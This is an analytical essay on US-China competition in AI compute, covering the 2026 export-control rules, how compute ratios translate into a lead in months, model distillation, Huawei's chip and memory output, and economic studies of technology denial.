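Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthens its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. The figure describes what a stricter policy might achieve, so it does not show that existing controls have already produced such a gap. It is believable, though, because without any smuggled chips China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the ratio would have been about 11 to 1.

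The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, examined the opposite policy and projected that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those sales would have raised the 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the middle row of the table above to about 4.9 million, before counting China's own production in 2026. The projection assumes that China would take the chips, but Beijing held up the orders, so loosening the controls had little effect on the gap.

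Longer-term forecasts depend as much on Chinese chip production as on American restrictions, so Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 put the ratio of American to Chinese computing power anywhere from 3:1 to 17:1. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world total will rise to about 15% by 2031, based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With its assumptions for Europe and the rest of the world, that leaves the United States with about 69%, a ratio of 4.6:1. Those shares are measured in gigawatts, so the ratio in processing power could be nearly twice as large if Chinese chips still needed about twice as much electricity for the same work.

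Of the tightened controls, the November 2026 rule on remote access should have a visible effect soonest. ChinaTalk models that effect as a delay in the growth of China's large clusters. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, China's compute growth would be a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. The delay in the quality of Chinese models would probably be shorter than this hardware delay. Uncertainty about how much renting the rule will stop explains about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

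The rule exempts computers that only run recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of the rented compute could stay available. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang a week after the rule appeared.

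ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. Those chips would appear in both the customs and ownership data as part of the American lead.

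## Whether a compute gap produces an AI lead

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only six or seven months ahead. Even a very large compute advantage gives a fairly modest lead, partly because a model's ability rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute that goes into it. If ten times the compute raises ability by one step, a hundred times raises it by only two.

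### Turning a compute ratio into months

To convert a ratio into months, one can ask how long ago the leading country was using as little compute as its rival uses now. Suppose the compute behind the leading models grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the compute ratio is *R*. The leader had 1/*R* of its present compute *t* years ago, where *g*ᵗ = *R*. That gives

*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put *g*, the annual growth factor, at 5. At that rate, a compute ratio of 7 implies a lead of about 15 months, and a ratio of 16, the estimate for training compute alone, implies about 21 months. The actual lead is less than half as long as either estimate.

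A Chinese developer training a model in 2026 can use most of the methods known in 2026, but the formula assumes that Chinese methods are as out of date as Chinese computing power. Epoch AI defines "effective compute" as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability halves every eight months, the rate CNAS reports, software becomes about 2.8 times as efficient each year and effective compute grows about 14-fold. When both countries have the same methods, 14 replaces 5 in the formula.

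| Compute ratio | Lead if the rival's methods are as old as its compute | Lead if both use the same methods | Same methods, but training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 15 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 16 to 1 | 21 months | 13 months | 17 months |

The last column covers the possibility that training compute will grow more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute has grown faster, partly because the top developers keep taking a larger share of that computing power. Epoch AI expects total chip production to constrain these developers more once their share is much bigger. At a given compute ratio, the follower would then need more months to reach the leader's present level.

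If both sides use the same methods, the national compute ratio of 7 to 1 predicts a lead of nine months, close to the actual lead. But individual companies train the models, and the compute gap between companies can be wider than the national one. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

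Software may also help followers more than the eight-month figure implies. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares models' training compute with their test scores and finds that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. If it falls 20-fold a year, roughly what the author expects for the coming year, even a compute ratio of 16 would give a lead of only seven months. However, some of the models compared learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so distillation probably accounts for part of this rate.

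### Measures of the lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Using this index, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, averaging seven.

Government tests give similar results. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. When the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones. But Chris McGuire told CFR that a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

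User-preference rankings make the race look closer, because people asking ordinary questions often cannot tell which model is better at hard ones. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%". That figure is based on scores of 1,503 for an Anthropic model and 1,464 for a ByteDance model on Arena, a site where people compare two answers and pick the better one. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A difference of 39 points means that users prefer the Anthropic model about 56% of the time. Users preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini by the same margin, yet those two models are about six points apart on Epoch's index, or five months of progress at the recent rate.

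Even a good index does not give a single figure for the US lead in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that new models appear at intervals and seldom have equal scores, so an analyst has to compare a model with the nearest one above or below it, or fit a smooth line. The lead also looks smallest just after a Chinese release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3's successor scored 47 in November, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that hurt Chinese models.

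All these measures compare released models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait a while before releasing their best models, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How much distillation contributes

ChinaTalk estimates that China would trail by 13 to 14 months if it could not learn from American models. It starts with the seven-month gap that Epoch observed and adds the time China gains from American advances. For that gain it relies mainly on the Institute for Progress (IFP), which started from the 16-to-1 compute ratio. IFP calculated that this ratio should produce a lead of about 13 months, then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. 80,000 Hours says distillation is worth as much to Chinese companies as four times the chips. That is consistent with IFP's halving of the lead, because cutting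 the ratio from 16 to 4 halves its logarithm.

The two totals agree partly because ChinaTalk borrowed IFP's estimate, so they do not confirm each other. IFP's 13-month estimate also matches the formula only if both countries have the same methods, which suggests that it already allows for a good deal of copying. The result also depends on the compute ratio. If the ratio is closer to 10 to 1, the lead expected from compute is ten months, which leaves only three or four months to attribute to distillation.

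IFP's estimate of the effect of distillation rests largely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. DeepSeek trained smaller "student" models on 800,000 worked solutions written by R1. Epoch AI calculates that this reduced the training compute a student needed by several orders of magnitude on one set of mathematics problems, but only several-fold on a set of graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, close to R1's 72%, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 34%. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning, whereas American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning.

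Chinese companies have tried distillation on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to collect data from its Claude models. MiniMax alone may have gathered 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in the R1 experiments. But the amount of data is weak evidence of the benefit. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the reported campaigns probably had very mixed effects. A distilled model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, and the developer has to supply the compute for that itself. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent.

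ByteDance offers a rough test of whether distillation helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 to stop distilling other companies' models. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, he acknowledged that stopping was making ByteDance fall behind, but he thought distillation could only help China narrow the gap, not overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says he also reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate how far his company was falling behind, so his admission is fairly good evidence that distillation helps. ByteDance can also stop more easily than most AI companies. Interconnected, a technology blog, points out that laboratories inside large companies can train on data from the parent's other businesses, while independent ones have much less data of their own.

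American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations with Claude as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a model that edits files on a customer's computer reveals every step it takes. If the safeguards hold and Chinese models are still only seven months behind at the end of 2027, IFP's estimate will have been much too high.

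### Copied methods, talent and efficiency

Matching an AI advance takes fewer resources than making it first, even without distillation. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, several companies produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Followers can also wait for the price of specialised training data to fall. CNAS (2026) also lists industrial espionage among the ways China closes the gap.

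Chinese AI companies and their foreign rivals learn from each other's methods, particularly when the Chinese companies publish theirs. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy what worked elsewhere.

China benefits less from AI talent than the size of its workforce suggests. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, but many of them work in the United States. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

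DeepSeek's R1 is still the best-known example of matching a rival's model with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI had for its comparable model four months earlier, although the OpenAI figure is speculative. Four months of software progress at the usual rate would reduce the compute needed by only about 30%. DeepSeek's engineers were very good, but they also knew that OpenAI's approach worked before they tried it.

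R1 is weak evidence against chip controls. Heim and Huang noted in *DeepSeek* (January 2025) that the company had trained on the H800, which was legal to buy until October 2023 and for its purposes performed about as well as the restricted H100. Large developers can also use DeepSeek's efficiency improvements to build more capable models, so if both countries adopt them, the ratio of their computing power stays the same.

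### Dividing the chips

A country's compute produces a leading model only if enough of it goes to one developer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a fivefold American compute advantage might yield a lead of only three to six months, because American chips are spread among many companies and uses, and China could catch up by concentrating its own.

By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI alone used nearly as much compute at the end of 2025 as there was in all of China. If a single Chinese project had received half of China's chips, OpenAI would have had 1.8 times its compute, and the formula would predict a lead of only three months. Pooling the chips would have been difficult because they belonged to rival companies, many were H20s, which are poor for training, and many were in use serving customers. Still, Beijing could narrow the gap that matters most by pooling the chips China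 already has, without obtaining more.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also move further ahead of Chinese developers even if the ratio between the two countries' total compute stays at 7 to 1, because both companies have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

### Chip controls or money

The United States was ahead before the controls could have had much effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first rules, and Heim and Huang date the real restrictions on chips only from October 2023. American companies also have far more money. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even with unrestricted access to chips, a Chinese startup would struggle to buy as many as its American competitors.

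China's largest technology companies have tried to buy far more chips than they received. Beijing held up their orders of H200s for use in China, and Washington held up ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for data centres abroad. Government restrictions therefore seem to limit these companies more than money does. Both probably limit startups such as Moonshot, which make some of China's best models.

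Trends in the lead do not settle the question either. If the controls were working well, one might expect the lead to have grown, but the British tests found that it shrank between 2025 and 2026. Defenders of the controls can reply that it would have shrunk further without them. Tang Jie of Zhipu, however, has said that the gap "is actually widening". Executives in both countries have reasons to describe their own position as precarious, because Chinese executives want money and chips from their government and American ones want protection from competitors.

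### What the November 2026 rule is doing

The rule on remote access offers better evidence, because it cuts off companies that were already paying for compute. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in November 2026, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who says the company expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas access. Compute available in China could not make up the shortfall. The source thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around mid-2027.

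If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year. That is close to a worst case, because Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, and a model that takes longer to build may be a bigger improvement. The estimate also comes from one anonymous source describing a complete cut-off, whereas existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

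Zhipu's delay is harder to interpret. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and one source said the new rule could push the release into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expects blocked distillation to affect the later stages of training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagships, while the loss of rented chips affects pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities.

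The American lead is measured against China's best developer, which may not be the one that restrictions on compute hurt most. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lead could grow to nine months. That would be a real gain for the United States, but well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

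### Running models at scale

Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, and that number grows in proportion to compute, not to its logarithm. If two countries' models need the same amount of compute to run, the country with seven times the compute can run seven times as many copies, or let each copy work seven times as long on a problem. A compute gap that produces a lead of only a few months could therefore still give the United States several times as much AI labour as its rival.

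Chinese companies have felt this shortage. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it had to acknowledge complaints that the service was extremely slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that the chip restrictions hurt Chinese companies most when they run their models for customers. It adds that this helps explain why they publish their models, since customers can then run them on someone else's chips.

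A lack of compute for running models can also slow the development of better ones. Somala explains in *Ban the H20* that developers run reasoning models to generate training data for their successors, and that agents learning by trial and error also need a lot of compute. American companies now devote more than half of their compute to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

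China may need less compute for the uses it cares about most. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US congressional commission USCC, argues that American controls are badly suited to stopping China from using AI across its factories and collecting the data this produces. Efficient open models reduce the compute these uses need. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Beijing is also encouraging companies to distil large models into small ones for manufacturing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese strategy as accepting a lag in models and trying to win on applications, such as robots and drones. That strategy makes sense if AI keeps improving gradually, but it would be a serious mistake if a slightly better model could soon build a much better one.

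### AI systems that do AI research

Companies with more compute can use more copies of better models to do their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. These companies' lead in AI capability could then grow even if the compute ratio did not. They might also keep their best research models private, leaving distillers only weaker ones to copy. Some Chinese researchers worry that models able to build their own successors will depend on infrastructure that companies relying on distillation have never had to develop.

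Measuring the lead in months could hide this change. If AI systems doubled the speed of American research, a seven-month lead would represent as much progress as the United States now makes in 14 months. China might still reach each level of ability seven months after the United States, but it would face a much stronger rival in the meantime.

The effect could be smaller if experiments, which need their own compute, still limit progress, or if new methods leak as quickly as the old ones did. Leaks would matter more than before, because a single stolen model could give China automated researchers as well as a better product. China would still need the chips to run those researchers in large numbers.

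## Whether denial has sped up China's chip industry

Critics of denial credit the controls for the fast growth of Chinese chipmakers since October 2022. Fast growth alone does not prove that they sped up the industry, because nobody can observe how large or advanced it would be now without the controls.

The answer also depends on what counts as China's own industry. Without controls, SMIC would probably have bought EUV machines from ASML and would now make much better chips, but with Dutch and American equipment. So the controls have probably reduced what Chinese plants can produce today while increasing the share of the work that Chinese suppliers can do. Output matters most for how much compute China has over the next few years, while independence from foreign suppliers matters more for how much leverage the United States keeps after that.

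### Withholding chips and withholding tools

When Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China, its customers there turn to Huawei, which gains revenue and users. But controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold Huawei back by limiting how many chips it can get made.

| American policy | Demand for Chinese AI chips | China's ability to make them |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and tools | Weak | Strong |
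| Sell chips, withhold tools and memory | Weak | Limited |
| Withhold chips, sell tools and memory | Strong | Strong |
| Withhold everything | Strong | Limited |

Chinese chipmakers would benefit most if the United States withheld chips but sold them the means to make their own, and for two years American policy was fairly close to that. The United States restricted sales of the best chips in October 2022 but allowed sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a component of advanced AI chips, until December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before those sales ended.

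Extra demand does little to raise chip output while a component is scarce. An AI chip needs both processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and memory, so the scarcer of the two limits how many chips can be made. If memory is short, more customers for Huawei lead to longer queues and higher prices. Higher prices make a new memory plant more profitable, but the plant takes years to build.

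Chipmaking tools are a separate market from chips, so a rule that holds back SMIC can help the Chinese toolmakers that supply it. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's short-term access to advanced technology but have also made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and better coordinated.

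### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Huawei's chips will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's will have that of 23 million, so Huawei will produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Epoch calculated the Huawei figure from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below gives Epoch's chip counts in H100 equivalents, counting a chip from any of the Ascend 950 models as about 0.5 of an H100 and an older 910C as about 0.8.

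| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power this year relies on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out before the year ends.

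The design of Huawei's new chip, the 950, also shows the effect of the controls. The older 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of these dies. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, and it cut the 950's dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably because large dies made at SMIC have too many faults. By Epoch's conversion, the 950 is less powerful than the 910C. The conversion slightly understates the 950's power, because the 950 can do 8-bit calculations directly and the 910C cannot, but Huawei has clearly lost manufacturing capability that it used to get from TSMC.

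Epoch also forecasts that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. This figure is not comparable with the 4% for 2026, which includes chips with foreign HBM and chips with slower memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei makes about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and would make about 1% in 2028. Its output of these chips would grow roughly eightfold in two years, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's output would grow about fourfold, to nearly 100 million. The ratio would move slightly in China's favour, but the absolute gap would quadruple.

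Huawei could do better than that by smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or continuing to use slower memory. Epoch tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion. Its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) makes the more alarming forecast that China's several hundred DUV machines will print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. The two estimates are compatible, because each of Huawei's chips uses two dies and a die is not much use without memory. But if AEI is right about the dies, Huawei's output could rise quickly once memory becomes easier to get.

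### How market share can rise while the gap widens

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* reports that the foreign share will fall from 34% to 21% in a year. People often cite such figures as proof that the controls have backfired.

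Chinese suppliers' market share can rise because they sell more or because foreign suppliers sell less. If Chinese suppliers had sold the same amount in 2026 as in 2025 and foreign suppliers had sold half as much, the Chinese share would still have risen from 66% to 79%. American bans and Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H20 and H200 have both kept foreign sales down.

Chinese sales did grow, of course. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. But the compute gap depends on how fast the United States is adding chips, which does not enter into a Chinese market share at all. An example with invented numbers shows the difference:

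| New compute | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made, sold in China | 100 | 180 |
| Foreign-made, sold in China | 50 | 45 |
| Chinese suppliers' share of the market | 67% | 80% |
| Sold in the United States | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Compute ratio | 6.7 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

Chinese suppliers nearly double their sales here and win four-fifths of the market, yet China falls further behind.

The TrendForce figure probably overstates China's independence too. It covers only the domestic server market, so it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also counts a Huawei 910C as Chinese even if its processor dies came from TSMC and its memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

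To leave China with more compute, faster domestic growth would also have to outweigh the imports it lost. Even if the controls caused every chip that Huawei makes in 2026, which nobody claims, China would have gained 880,000 H100-equivalents. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the January 2026 rule alone could have let in as many as 2 million H200s if Beijing had wanted them. So far, any acceleration has almost certainly been too small to give China more compute than it would have had under free trade in chips. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese output keeps multiplying.

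### Money, customers and software

Beijing was funding its chip industry long before the export controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, added about 204 billion in 2019, and added 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in May 2024, in what CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes as the third round in a decade. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, which is a modest acceleration. But even the 2019 round came after American action against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, so the comparison does not show what Beijing would have spent without American pressure. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* also cites a newer venture capital fund of about $138 billion, which covers chips among other technologies.

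Solar manufacturing gives a rough idea of what might have happened without controls. The United States never restricted the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Naura, one of China's leading chip toolmakers, is also a leader in solar equipment. It attributes Chinese toolmakers' weaker position in chips to chip technology being much harder. Chinese toolmakers can therefore succeed without an embargo to protect them, but the solar comparison doesn't show how much an embargo helps when the machines are harder to build.

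The controls probably changed customers' behaviour more than the government's, because chip plants that could no longer count on American machines had to try local ones. Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Chinese officials have told chip plants to buy half of their tools from domestic makers and data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. The government would have found such rules much harder to impose when American suppliers looked reliable.

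A shortage of Nvidia chips has pushed Chinese AI developers to do more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips, which gives Huawei feedback that subsidies cannot buy. Nvidia's software became so good partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults that Nvidia then fixed. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help improve CANN, Huawei's equivalent, in the same way. They also tend to publish their models, so Huawei can see what its next chips will have to run. Epoch considers this process real but still at an early stage.

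The record of models built on Chinese chips is mixed. Bresnick reports that Zhipu has released a model trained on domestic hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says the attempt delayed the model and that DeepSeek still served users mostly with Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years and use Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to. The controls have therefore given Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, while slowing those customers' work.

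### The latest on lithography and memory

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is improving too, and Epoch expects TSMC's processes to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

SMIC would need EUV machines to do much better. An earlier CSIS essay reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to manufacture in volume by 2027. Epoch now thinks Chinese efforts are unlikely to produce such machines until after 2030, so the 2027 target was probably too optimistic. The effort is still large. American Affairs counts about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography within a network of about two thousand companies around Huawei. China has never been able to buy an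 EUV machine, so some of this work would have gone ahead even without Washington's 2022 export controls.

Huawei is also trying to avoid the problem by stacking layers of circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors for its area. American rules do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, by the end of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Here, controls have clearly redirected Chinese research towards foreign equipment that is still on sale.

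Folding an AI chip is much harder than folding a phone chip, because its dies are larger and so more likely to contain a fault. If 70% of dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, and faults are spread evenly, then the share of dies measuring *A* square millimetres that work is 0.7 raised to the power *A*/137. Both dies in a stack must work, so the share of working stacks is the square of that figure.

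| Die area | Working dies | Working two-die stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (about the size of a die in the Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² (close to the largest possible) | 12% | Under 2% |

Huawei can improve these odds by testing dies before it bonds them, but it does not plan a folded AI chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack much denser layers in 2028.

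Denial is more likely to have sped up China's memory production. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only about 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecasts 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. When Huawei could still buy HBM from Samsung, CXMT had much less reason to take on such a difficult product. But a worldwide memory shortage has also raised prices and given every memory maker a reason to expand, so the timing doesn't prove that denial caused the growth. CXMT's HBM is also about two generations behind the best.

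If CXMT keeps to that schedule, the memory controls will hurt Huawei most in 2026 and 2027, after the stockpile is gone and before Chinese supply can replace it. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei in 2026, but will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Huawei's weak processors will be a bigger part of its problem. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

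### What studies of Chinese companies have found

Testing whether denial has sped up China's chip industry requires comparing restricted companies with similar companies that were not restricted. Economists have done this for older or broader controls than those on AI chips. They measure how much the restricted companies changed after the controls began and subtract the change at the others over the same period.

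*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule on exports to China with possible military uses. Officials first listed 77 product categories and then dropped 18, which created a comparison group. Companies that had imported the controlled products cut those imports from the United States by 89.5% relative to companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, but their sales fell by 3.4%.

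The largest effect was on Chinese companies that made the controlled goods themselves. Their patents in related technologies rose by 361%, but from almost nothing, so the increase came to 0.07 patents a year per supplier, or one a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so suppliers that had tried and failed by then would be missing. The results for importers are more reliable, though still uncertain. When the economists matched companies more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

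Studies of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of particular organisations, have found worse results for the targets. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched 182 blacklisted companies with similar ones from a set of about 28,000. Blacklisting reduced their patents by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from blacklisted companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while the others tended to patent more. Companies in fields that supply technology to the blacklisted ones also patented slightly more.

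Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that blacklisting cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but did not generally drive companies out of business. They could not tell how many companies had moved work to new affiliates that were not on the list, so these figures may overstate how much the companies shrank.

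Albertson and colleagues also cite four papers in which blacklisting led to more research or patents. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* similarly finds that research intensity at listed Chinese manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the year after the restrictions, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise while spending falls. A company whose revenue fell by 58% could halve its research budget and still report a similar increase. The two studies cover different companies, so this may not have happened, but the intensity figure is weak evidence that the manufacturers did more research.

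Patent filings are also an uncertain measure of innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% after American restrictions, compared with applications at other patent offices. Its explanation is that a shrinking American market gave Chinese technology companies less incentive to innovate, which lowered their patent filings in all overseas markets. But a company may also file fewer foreign patents because it expects to sell less abroad, even if it is inventing as much as before.

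Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, traced who sold to whom and found that blacklisted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. These companies also bought more goods from their existing suppliers in other countries, including lithography machines from ASML before the Dutch government restricted them. The American suppliers did not find new customers to make up for the lost sales. Their share prices fell by 2.5%, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value, and their revenue and employment fell too.

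In most of these studies, companies that lose access suffer, while companies that can sell them a replacement benefit. Huawei and SMIC, both on the Entity List, are like the companies that lose access when they need foreign tools or memory. Chinese toolmakers and CXMT are like the companies that sell replacements, as is Huawei when it sells chips to companies that would rather have Nvidia's. These findings support the critics about the parts of the industry that make substitutes. They do not show whether China makes more AI chips than it otherwise would have, because none of the studies measures chip output or isolates the effect of the October 2022 rules.

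### Four older cases of denial

Earlier embargoes have run long enough to show how they turned out.

| Case | What the United States withheld | Time to a substitute | Quality of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese supercomputers, 2015 | Intel processors | About a year, after many years of earlier work | Faster at arithmetic, slower at moving data |
| Chinese satellites, 1999 | Satellites and their parts | About six years from Europe, nearly ten from China | European ones good; early Chinese ones failed |
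| Indian supercomputers, late 1980s | A top Cray machine | About three years | Fast on paper, hard to program, with British processors |
| The Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994 | Computers, chips and machine tools, among much else | About seven years for IBM's main computer family | Usable copies that stayed behind |

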